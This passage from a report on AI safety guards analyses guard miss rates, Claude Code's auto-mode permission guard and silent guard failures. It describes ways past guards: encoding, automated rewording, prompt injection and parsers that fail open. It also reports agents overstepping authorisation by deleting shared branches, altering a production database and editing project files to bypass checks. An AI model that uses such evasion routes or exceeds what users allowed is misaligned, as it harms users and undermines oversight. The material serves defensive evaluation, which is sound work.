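Many guards were trained on single prompts or short conversations, so a long log of tool calls is unlike anything in their training data. Unfamiliar text can cause false alarms as well as misses. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions, and it then answered even harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

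### Reasoning and missing actions

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may contain harmful details even when the model refuses to help. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model's reasoning includes ways to conceal it, but the model then declines to help. This matters in a multi-agent system if the software passes one agent's reasoning to the next.

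Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards on 5,000 combinations of prompt, reasoning and answer. The average F1 score was 76% on prompts, 71% on final answers and 66% on reasoning. Fourteen of the guards scored highest on prompts and lowest on reasoning. WildGuard, for instance, scored 86% on prompts and 60% on reasoning. Most of the labels came from a majority vote of three language models, so some of the guards' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

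Simple encoding caused much larger drops. When attackers encoded the original request, for example in Base64 or with a Caesar cipher, the F1 score of YuFeng-XGuard, the best guard on reasoning, fell from 84% to 39%.

A guard can also judge every action correctly and still miss harm that comes from something the agent failed to do. Feng and colleagues use the term "obligation" for a required safety action that the agent has not carried out. In one of their cases, a coding agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The new feature worked, but the agent had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old cookie would still open the account.

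Such omissions may be more common than forbidden actions. Feng and colleagues found unfulfilled obligations in 57% of the runs in which the model GLM-5.3 produced working code, and forbidden actions in 30% of them, although they relied on another language model to classify the failures.

They then asked guards and general models to list the missing actions in 240 trajectories, half of which had none. Qwen3Guard found 5.6% of the missing actions, AgentDoG 1.5 found 1.8% and Llama Guard 3 found none, partly because these guards normally classify content or actions rather than list omissions. The task is hard for general models too. Claude Opus 4.8 found 49%, the most of any existing model. Five general models averaged 43% when at most four actions followed the point where the first obligation arose, and 25% when more than 16 did. A guard that Feng and colleagues trained for this task found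 58%.

### Differences between professional domains

A guard that works well in one profession may miss most of the harm in another. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, collected more than 150 official policies, among them bar association rules and financial regulators' guidance. They used language models to write over 100,000 examples that break or respect the rules, and tested 19 guards on them. The table shows the recall of four guards in five of the eight domains:

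| Guard | Finance | Law | Education | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 86% | 74% | 84% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 64% | 65% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 66% | 23% | 29% | 76% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | under 1% | 2% | under 1% | 2% |

Azure Content Safety, a Microsoft service, probably scored near zero because it looks for general categories such as hate and violence. Forging evidence or cheating in an exam can be described in polite language. Llama Guard 4's recall ranged from 76% in cybersecurity to just over 3% on breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

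Every guard did poorly on code generation, where the best recall was 56%. That is worrying for operators whose agents write and run code. The test is harder than ordinary traffic in one respect, because Kang and colleagues made many of the safe examples by rewriting unsafe ones on the same topic. The test also predates several newer guards.

None of the eight domains is medicine. The hospital could use these results to rule out a guard that does badly everywhere, but it would need its own labelled examples to estimate how often a guard would miss a dangerous change to a chart.

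### Repeated attempts

Even a low miss rate leaves a considerable risk if harmful items keep arriving. A guard with miss rate m blocks a single harmful attempt with probability 1 − m. If attempts are independent, it blocks all of k attempts with probability (1 − m)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ.

With m = 0.1 and k = 7, this is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A miss rate of 10% is good by current standards. PolyGuard's 8-billion-parameter version had the highest F1 score of the 18 guards on the prompts in TRACE, and it missed 9.6% of the harmful ones. Reducing the miss rate to 1% raises the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of at least one miss from 7 to 69. That would help against occasional accidents, but a script can send 69 requests in a few minutes.

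Real attempts are seldom independent. If a guard always gives the same verdict to the same input, resending identical text leaves the attacker's chance of success at 10%. Some guards are less consistent. Zheng and colleagues report that TS-Guard's verdicts flipped for 8.6% of unsafe actions, so repeating a failed attempt unchanged may occasionally succeed.

Misses can also cluster. A guard might block every harmful request in English and miss every one in a language it can't read. If one attacker in ten writes in that language, the average miss rate is 10%, and only 10% of attackers ever succeed, however many attempts each makes. The formula would overstate how many attackers get through, and it wouldn't show that all seven attempts succeed for those who do.

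An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. If rewording raises the miss rate in equal steps from 10% on the first attempt to 40% on the seventh, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. Software can automate the rewording. Kang and colleagues used programs that added text to a harmful request and repeatedly adjusted that text based on the guard's response. They found that all the guards they tested remained vulnerable.

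Operators sometimes let a blocked agent try again. In the desktop experiment by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, a blocked agent received an explanation and could propose an action up to two more times. If all three proposals were unsafe and the guard had an independent 31% chance of missing each, the chance that one would pass would be 67%. The explanation is meant to steer the agent towards a safe action, so the real risk depends on how the agent responds to it.

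The formula applies when a single successful attempt is enough to cause harm. If an attack needs several steps and the guard could recognise each as harmful, the guard has several chances to stop it. If there are three such steps and the guard independently misses each one 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries (0.1³). But if only the last step looks harmful, the guard has one chance, and the attack succeeds one time in ten.

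False blocks accumulate in the same way. A guard with a 5% false-block rate that checks nine harmless steps interrupts about 37% of harmless runs (1 − 0.95⁹), assuming independent errors. Long tasks therefore push operators towards a more permissive threshold, which raises the miss rate. This pressure is especially strong where a guard replaces human approval, as in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, because people use such a guard to be interrupted less.

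## A guard in place of human approval: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code writes software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer to approve most of these actions first. Developers approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who approve actions all day stop reading them.

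The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them. Stronger evidence is that developers started a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

Anthropic's incident log shows why that is risky. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another tried to alter a database that live services depend on. Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeager" because the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

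In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a guard approves or blocks actions in the developer's place.

### Which actions reach the guard

Ordinary code sorts the agent's actions before the guard checks any of them. Actions that only read, such as opening or searching a file, run without a check. So do edits to files in the project folder, because developers can review and reverse them with version control. Users can also write rules that always allow or forbid particular commands. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command. The guard checks most of what remains, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and edits outside the project.

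Because edits to project files are exempt from the guard's checks, the guard can miss actions the user didn't authorise. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling a user's old jobs on a shared computing cluster. In the test environment, files in the project folder recorded the state of the jobs and other resources. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those files instead. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that skipped the guard, and 51 of those went beyond what the user had authorised.

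According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the guard reviews edits to certain protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, but not edits to ordinary project files.

### What the guard reads

The guard is a general-purpose Claude model that follows a long prompt. Anthropic used Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and the default is now Sonnet 5. The prompt lists more than 20 kinds of action to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. It also tells the guard to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise.

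The guard reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose from the guard's input so that it can't influence the guard to approve something. It also removes tool results, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send a file of passwords to an outside address. The guard never reads the page, but it reads the call that would send the file and can detect that the user didn't request it.

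The drawback is that the guard can't check facts that appear only in tool results. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the guard can't determine whether that ID came from a list of the user's jobs or the agent made it up.

Anthropic also tested the guard with other inputs. The guard did worse on overeager actions when its input included the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

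The agent still reads tool results, so a separate scanner checks them first. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the scanner adds a warning and passes the result on. The hospital assistant would still read the hidden instruction in the referral letter, but with a warning to be suspicious of it.

### Two stages

The guard judges each action in up to two stages. In the fast first stage, the model answers with a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the same text with an instruction to reason before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the guard rarely uses time and tokens on reasoning.

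For the March launch, Anthropic tested both stages on harmless and overeager actions from its own employees' use of Claude Code, and on data leaks it generated artificially.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can release an action but cannot catch one that the fast stage missed. It therefore reduces false blocks but increases misses. By these figures, of the actions that the fast stage flags, it releases about 95% of the harmless ones, 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the leaks.

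The 17% miss rate for overeager actions matters most for everyday use, but it is also the least certain figure. It is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30% (by Wilson's method).

The interval also accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for the guard to catch too.

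### Handoffs and repeated blocks

Claude Code can delegate part of a task to a subagent, and the guard checks both ends of that handoff. Before the subagent starts, the guard reads the task the main agent has written for it. Without this check, whatever the main agent asked for would look authorised, because its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's session. The subagent's actions then go through the same checks as the main agent's.

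The guard checks a task before it is handed to a subagent and can stop the handoff. When the subagent finishes, the guard reviews its work, in case something the subagent read along the way had hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the subagent's report but still delivers it.

A block doesn't end the session. The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. These limits restrict an agent that keeps trying, but they are fairly loose. If the guard independently missed each attempt 17% of the time, at least one of three attempts would get through in about 43% of cases. The limit of 20 is needed because an agent that mixes permitted actions with forbidden ones may never be blocked three times in a row.

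Some runs have no developer to ask, for example when a script starts Claude Code overnight. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit on repeated blocks. It now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

### Mistakes about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the guard's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It later added a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside, that the guard should block even if the user asks for them.

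Ji and colleagues, who are independent researchers, tested this weakness with requests that left open exactly which jobs, files or services the agent could touch. Among the actions the guard read, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. The researchers warn against comparing these results with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks deliberately place permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

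In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the same tasks on a newer version with Sonnet 5 as the guard. The guard blocked 11 of 24 unauthorised actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), so it barely distinguished between them. Its verdicts also varied between runs. It missed 13 of the unauthorised actions originally, then 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted all 24 on two other occasions.

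Much of this was due to missing information rather than a fault in the guard. Yang and colleagues tested three coding agents, which proposed 143 unauthorised actions in total. In 132 cases, the rule that made the action unauthorised appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. For instance, one request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but didn't say that other people's files were off limits.

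When a sentence stating the permitted scope was added, Claude Code's guard missed only 8% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 2% of the authorised ones. The agents improved too, and none of the three proposed an unauthorised action in 384 new runs with the scope stated. The added sentences were designed to be complete and correct, which a busy developer's instructions often won't be. Even so, stating the scope takes little effort, and it helped more than a stronger guard model. In the other two products, Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger model didn't reduce misses at all.

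### The guard against 1,053 people

A guard with these weaknesses may still be better than the person it replaces. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the guard.

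The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the guard caught 937 (89%). The published counts allow a full breakdown:

| | Guard blocked | Guard allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers also became less careful over a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The guard's block rate didn't change with session length.

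The table also shows that a habitual reviewer would add little protection behind the guard. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the guard let through.

The testers stood in for working developers, but they were probably less careful because the projects weren't their own and they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. They were probably also less able to spot danger, because they knew less than a developer would about which files and servers mattered. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, although not for what, and this may have made them more careful.

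A developer at work would probably catch more than 13.6%, but nobody has measured how much more. A developer could do several times better than the testers and still do worse than the guard. The decline over a session is also likely to occur in real work, since repetition tires people whether or not the code is their own.

The commands were "clearly dangerous", so the guard's 89% is a poor guide to ambiguous cases. Anthropic paid for the study and published it in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, so the company had an interest in the result.

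### Flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

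Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real developers working on their own projects. But the developers chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. If many developers do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual review works better. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary ones.

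### Tests by outside firms

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It then shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic strengthened the guard. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved guard caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

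Apollo Research's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), describes the work as a pilot and confirms that Anthropic acted on Apollo's recommendations. It gives no miss rates, and neither account says who paid for the work. The 7% figure is based partly on attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the rate for unfamiliar attacks may be higher.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios 10 times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the guard works, because only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded on average even without it, when permission checks were bypassed.

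In the same tests, the equivalent guard in OpenAI's Codex had a clearer effect: it reduced the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%.

Ten runs of one scenario also provide less evidence than ten different scenarios. If every run of a scenario turned out the same way, the effective sample size would be 72, and a true success rate as high as about 4% could still produce no successes. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not the models in the test. Later in August, the software developer Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time.

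### What the rates mean in daily use

The effect of these rates depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure) and that the guard checks 10,000 actions. Ten of them are dangerous and 9,990 are harmless. With Anthropic's rates for real actions, and the testers' catch rate for comparison, the expected results are:

| Check | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
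|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Paid testers | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not measured |

The full guard makes about 8 correct blocks, 2 misses and 40 false blocks. Its reasoning stage adds one miss but removes about 800 false blocks. That tradeoff is good for most developers, because they would soon switch off a guard that stopped them 849 times. It is worse if the extra miss lets the agent delete a production database.

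About five in six blocks are still false. This is tolerable because a false block usually makes the agent retry once, without interrupting the developer. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to judge a guard by how often it blocks. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the guard is working. But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so a guard that never stopped anything dangerous could produce the same figure.

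If dangerous actions were ten times as common, the guard would still wrongly block about 40 safe actions, but it would miss 17 dangerous ones.

### From preview to default

Auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for one business plan and became generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against version 2.1.322 on 12 November, gives the same default.

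There are exceptions. Developers who had already chosen another mode keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Manual mode is the default for runs started by a script and for interactive sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. A hospital's programmers might therefore still approve commands by hand.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for developers who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. The August study supports replacing habitual approval with the guard, but it did not test careful review. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised developers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

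Developers can follow that advice without leaving auto mode. An "ask" rule makes Claude Code request approval before running a particular command, whatever the guard would have decided. Anthropic warns that the rule matches the command as written, so the agent can bypass it unintentionally by writing the command differently. A "deny" rule blocks a command before the guard checks it, which suits actions that should never run. It also depends on matching the command.

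An approval request is useful only if someone reads it. Even early in their sessions, when they had seen few requests, the paid testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. A developer who reserves manual approval for a few production changes has more time and more reason to read each request.

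## How a guard can fail without anyone noticing

The miss rates so far describe guards that were running as intended. A guard can also have a silent failure, in which it stops protecting the agent but the agent carries on working and no error or ordinary alarm alerts anyone.

### Loud and silent failures

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) classifies failures in gateways, the software that relays requests between applications and AI models. It calls a failure loud if standard monitoring shows it, for example as a crash, a failed health check or a server error code, and silent if the system passes its health checks and returns HTTP 200, the web's success code, while its replies are wrong. Most monitoring tools count error codes and measure delays, so engineers usually learn of a loud failure within minutes, but a silent one can last until somebody looks at the content of the replies.

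In one of Pandey and Singh's cases, a test gateway kept the histories of all conversations in a shared store. With five conversations at once, it worked almost perfectly. With 100, it mixed up fragments of different conversations, and their measure of continuity fell to about 28%. The gateway still returned HTTP 200 for every request. A guard behind such a gateway could return a correct verdict on the wrong conversation.

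The catalogue can't show how common silent failures are because it has only five cases, two of them silent, and none involves a guard. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents were silent failures. That figure is rough because one person compiled the dataset and the paper defines AI failures broadly enough to include Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software from 1999. Public records also can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

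A guard can fail silently in four main ways: the surrounding software misreads its verdict, the software stops waiting for it, a configuration change removes or weakens it, or its accuracy falls while its answers are still correctly formatted.

### Misread verdicts

The parser that reads a guard's verdicts may receive text its developer didn't expect. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, looked for weak checks in 40 open-source agent systems. One AI agent used a description, without seeing the code, to work out which checks each of 496 model calls needed. Another listed the checks in the code. A third compared the two lists, and three of the researchers reviewed the results.

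STORM, a research agent, prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No". The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the reply is "no" in lower case or a refusal to help.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The code returns "allow" if the reply is empty, if it can't parse the reply, or if the request fails. Five of the six paths through this code allow the call. Two later checks would block the call if they received an error, but the policy check returns an ordinary approval instead.

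In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy check denied a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that carries out clicks never reads the denial. The attack succeeded in four of five runs with a real model. The effect is the same as running a guard in audit mode, though no one intended it.

Weng and colleagues found code that treats a missing or invalid reply as acceptable in 30 of the 40 systems. Much of this code has nothing to do with safety, and the flaw may rarely matter to an attacker. Of 146 such flaws, 23 lay in code that an attack could exploit, and fixing the flaw itself would have hindered the attack in only one case. However, the researchers excluded code that runs only under non-default settings, so their count would leave out an optional safety check like the one in Gemini CLI.

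These mistakes are usually easy to fix once someone finds them. An operator can check for them by feeding the parser an empty reply, a refusal and a misspelt verdict, and seeing what it does with each. This test is worth repeating whenever the guard changes, since fine-tuning can make unclear replies more common.

### Late verdicts

Most programs that call a guard set a time limit. If the guard doesn't respond in time, the program must either block the item or continue without a verdict. If it continues, the agent's output doesn't show that the check was missed.

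*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) illustrates how much a guard's time limit matters. The system uses a guard, by default gpt-oss-safeguard, to stop developers from sending passwords and customer data to coding agents. Half of the guard's verdicts arrived within 0.67 seconds, but 5% took longer than 2.4 seconds. The system's 10-second limit leaves room for the slow ones. If an operator cut the limit to 2 seconds to make the agent feel faster, and let through any prompts the guard hadn't checked in time, more than 5% of prompts would go unchecked, and probably a larger share at busy times. An attacker might also be able to slow the guard, for instance with a very long document.

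### Configuration changes

An unrelated change can disable a guard. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an automated tool that added a line to eight scheduled jobs but left out the import the line needed. The line crashed in all eight. An error handler (ordinary code, not a guard model) caught the crash and skipped the new validation step, and every test passed. In another case, a component couldn't find a registry file and ran in an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry.

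A guard that follows a written policy can also fail when someone edits the policy badly. PolicyGuard's policy is a 106-line text file that staff can edit without touching any code. When Park and colleagues removed the definition of prompt injection, the share of sensitive prompts that PolicyGuard stopped fell by 46.8 percentage points. A careless edit could do the same in a live system, and the guard would still return verdicts because the shortened policy would still be valid.

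### Falling accuracy

A failure is hardest to notice when the guard still answers on time and in the right format but misses more harm than before. Fine-tuning may have changed its weights, the operator or a provider may have replaced the model, or the traffic may have changed.

Park and colleagues ran the same policy on several models, which shows what such a replacement could do:

| Model behind the policy | Sensitive prompts missed | Replies in valid JSON |
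|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 3.5% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 35.9% | 85% |

An operator who switched from gpt-oss-safeguard to Claude Haiku 4.5 would miss almost four times as many sensitive prompts, but a dashboard that tracked only formatting errors would show an improvement.

There is little public evidence of such declines in running systems. Pandey and Singh looked for reports of worsening model behaviour and found none that was specific and reproducible enough for their catalogue. They attribute this to the difficulty of documenting a gradual decline, but it could also be because declines are rare.

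*Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a thread on Microsoft's support site, is a possible example. A customer at LG Electronics reported that Microsoft's filter had begun to pass requests it used to block as highly violent, although LG hadn't changed its settings. A Microsoft moderator resolved the case by recommending filter settings but didn't explain the change. The two example requests asked for IT news and for news about Yemen, so the new verdicts were probably better than the old ones. At most, the thread suggests that a hosted guard's verdicts can change when the customer has changed nothing.

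### Eight weeks of postmortems

Wu, an independent researcher, kept unusually full records of failures in one working agent system, a personal assistant that writes summaries and sends them to its owner through messaging apps. The system runs on a single Mac, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. By June 2026 it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks on its configuration and behaviour.

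Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu wrote up 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator looked normal. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In about 70% of cases, a person noticed the problem by reading the system's output.

Wu then went back over 15 of the incidents and asked whether the automated checks that existed at the time could have caught them:

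| Result | Incidents (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Existing checks would have prevented it | 0 |
| Existing checks gave a partial warning | 2 |
| The failure was of a kind that no check had considered | 12 |
| Checks added afterwards at least partly block a repeat | 13 |

The zero is less striking than it looks because an incident entered the records only if the automated indicators had stayed normal. The records therefore leave out every fault that the tests caught, and can't show how many failures the tests prevented. The other rows are more useful to an operator. They show that most of these failures were of a kind nobody had thought to test for, and that a test could usually prevent a repeat.

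For months, 67 of the checks ran an empty string instead of their code, because the program didn't read the field that contained the code. An empty string produces no error, so all 67 passed. A separate summary counted only checks that returned "fail", not those that had crashed, so it could report no problems when many checks weren't working. An operator who counts a guard's "unsafe" verdicts but not its errors makes the same mistake.

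As Wu notes, one system can show that these mechanisms exist, but not how often they occur elsewhere. The system had one owner and one operating system, and most of the incidents didn't involve a guard model. Wu and Claude, which helped to build the system and draft the paper, classified the causes without independent reviewers. An owner who reads every summary closely may also find more faults than most people would. At least one mechanism has independent support, though, because Weng and colleagues found code that accepts missing or invalid replies in three quarters of the systems they studied.

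### Failing open and failing closed

When a guard gives no usable verdict, a system that fails open lets the item through, and a system that fails closed blocks it. Every developer who connects a guard to an agent makes this choice, sometimes without realising it, because the code has to do something with an empty reply.

Vendors have chosen differently. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives the default for its Guardrails library, a package of ready-made checks, and Microsoft documents the filter for models on its Azure cloud service. Both descriptions date from November 2025. The table sets them beside PolicyGuard and two coding agents:

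| System | If the guard gives no usable verdict | What the calling software receives |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | Blocks the prompt | A block |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Denies the action, with a few exceptions | A message that the check failed |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Continues, unless the developer turns on strict mode | The value "False", meaning that no alarm went off |
| Microsoft's Azure filter | Completes the request without filtering | HTTP 200, with an error message inside the response |
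| Gemini CLI's optional check | Allows the action | An ordinary approval |

OpenAI calls its library's default setting "fail-safe", a term engineers normally use for a system that ends up in a safe state when a fault occurs. OpenAI's example of a fault is an invalid model name. Under the default setting, a typo in that name could disable a check for every request, and the results would look as if the check had found nothing wrong. In strict mode, the library raises an error instead.

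If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the response contains an error code and the message "The contents are not filtered". A developer can write code that checks for this message and withholds the response, which makes the system fail closed. Code that checks only the HTTP status would treat the unfiltered response as normal.

Claude Code fails closed in most cases. Anthropic says that it denies an action if the guard model is unavailable, if it can't parse the guard's response, or if the server that reviews actions returns no verdict. When the guard model is unavailable, the message can name a cause, such as a timeout or an overloaded server, according to Anthropic's error guide. The agent can then tell a failed check from a judgement that the action is dangerous. Claude Code stops the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict from the server.

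One exception is that if a conversation is too long for Claude Code's own guard request and Claude Code can't shorten it, an interactive session asks the developer to approve the action. Another is that if the guard is unavailable when a subagent finishes, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work. That step fails open, so the main agent has to decide how far to trust the report.

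### The case against failing closed

Park and colleagues justify failing closed on the grounds that nobody can take back a leaked password, whereas a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a developer. But their own results show that failing closed can wrongly block many prompts. In a test with 927 prompts, 93 of the guard's replies weren't valid JSON. As described, PolicyGuard blocks such prompts, but the test used a more lenient parser that recovered the verdicts. If harmless and harmful prompts were equally likely to get a malformed reply, about 56 of the 93 were harmless. Blocking them would have added far more false blocks than the 17 that PolicyGuard made.

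An outage is more disruptive, because it can halt all work that depends on the guard. This happened in Claude Code when a user's login token expired or another session replaced it. Every request to the guard failed, and auto mode denied every action it was supposed to check until the token was renewed. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to refresh the token and try again.

Teams that lose working time to a guard may switch it off, which turns a short gap in protection into a permanent one. None of these studies measured how often that happens after an outage. The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that developers often bypass Claude Code's permission checks, though they did so to avoid approval requests rather than outages.

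Short outages may add very little to the risk of accidental harm. A guard that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the system fails open and harmful actions arrive evenly over time, 1 in 1,000 of them goes unchecked because of an outage. By comparison, a guard that misses 17% of harmful actions lets through 170 in 1,000 while it is running.

The stronger reasons to fail closed are unnoticed outages and attackers. An outage caused by a misspelt model name doesn't end on its own after 43 minutes, and an attacker who can cause an outage, or who knows when one has begun, can send anything through unchecked. A system that fails open with a loud alarm avoids unnoticed outages but is still exposed to attackers.

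Operators don't have to treat every action alike when a guard fails. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a control system for robots directed by language models. The system rejects ordinary actions if its checker fails, but allows a small set of emergency actions that people approved beforehand, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force or asking for help. The hospital assistant could similarly let the retrieval agent keep reading charts during an outage, while changes to a chart wait for a member of staff.

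Another option is a backup guard. When the server doesn't review a Claude Code session, Claude Code sends its own requests to a guard model and switches to another if the default is unavailable. This keeps the agent working, but the backup may have a different miss rate, so the operator needs to test it separately before relying on it.

### Why block counts hide a decline

Many operators track how many actions their guard blocks. This count can reveal that a guard has stopped working altogether. If a guard normally blocks 0.48% of actions, the chance that it blocks none of 1,000 is about 0.8%, so a count of zero should trigger an alarm. The count is much less useful for detecting a guard that is getting worse.

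Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its guard starts with a recall of 83% on overeager actions and a false-block rate of 0.4%, the rates from Anthropic's launch test of auto mode. The guard's recall then drops to 40%. The share of harmful actions and the drop in recall are invented.

| | Recall 83% | Recall 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 83 | 40 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 400 | 400 |
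| Share of all actions blocked | 0.48% | 0.44% |
| Harmful actions let through | 17 | 60 |

More than three times as many harmful actions get through, but the block rate falls only from 0.48% to 0.44%, because most blocks are false alarms. An operator would need about 156,000 actions to detect that drop reliably (for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power), and nothing else could change in the meantime. A rise in the false-block rate from 0.40% to 0.44% would cancel the drop. Even a clear fall in the block rate might only mean that fewer people had tried anything harmful that month.

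Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for cases where a measurement looks normal while the system is failing and no other signal reveals the problem. Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a suitable test would reveal if someone ran it. A fall in a guard's recall is the second kind, because an operator can send the guard harmful items and count how many it blocks.

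### Canary tests

A canary test sends a known harmful item through the live guard to check that the guard still blocks it. To run one, the hospital could create a fictitious patient and ask the assistant to delete that patient's allergies from the chart. The request should enter the system the same way as a doctor's request. Staff then look for a block in the guard's log. Because the patient is fictitious, no one is harmed if the guard misses the request.

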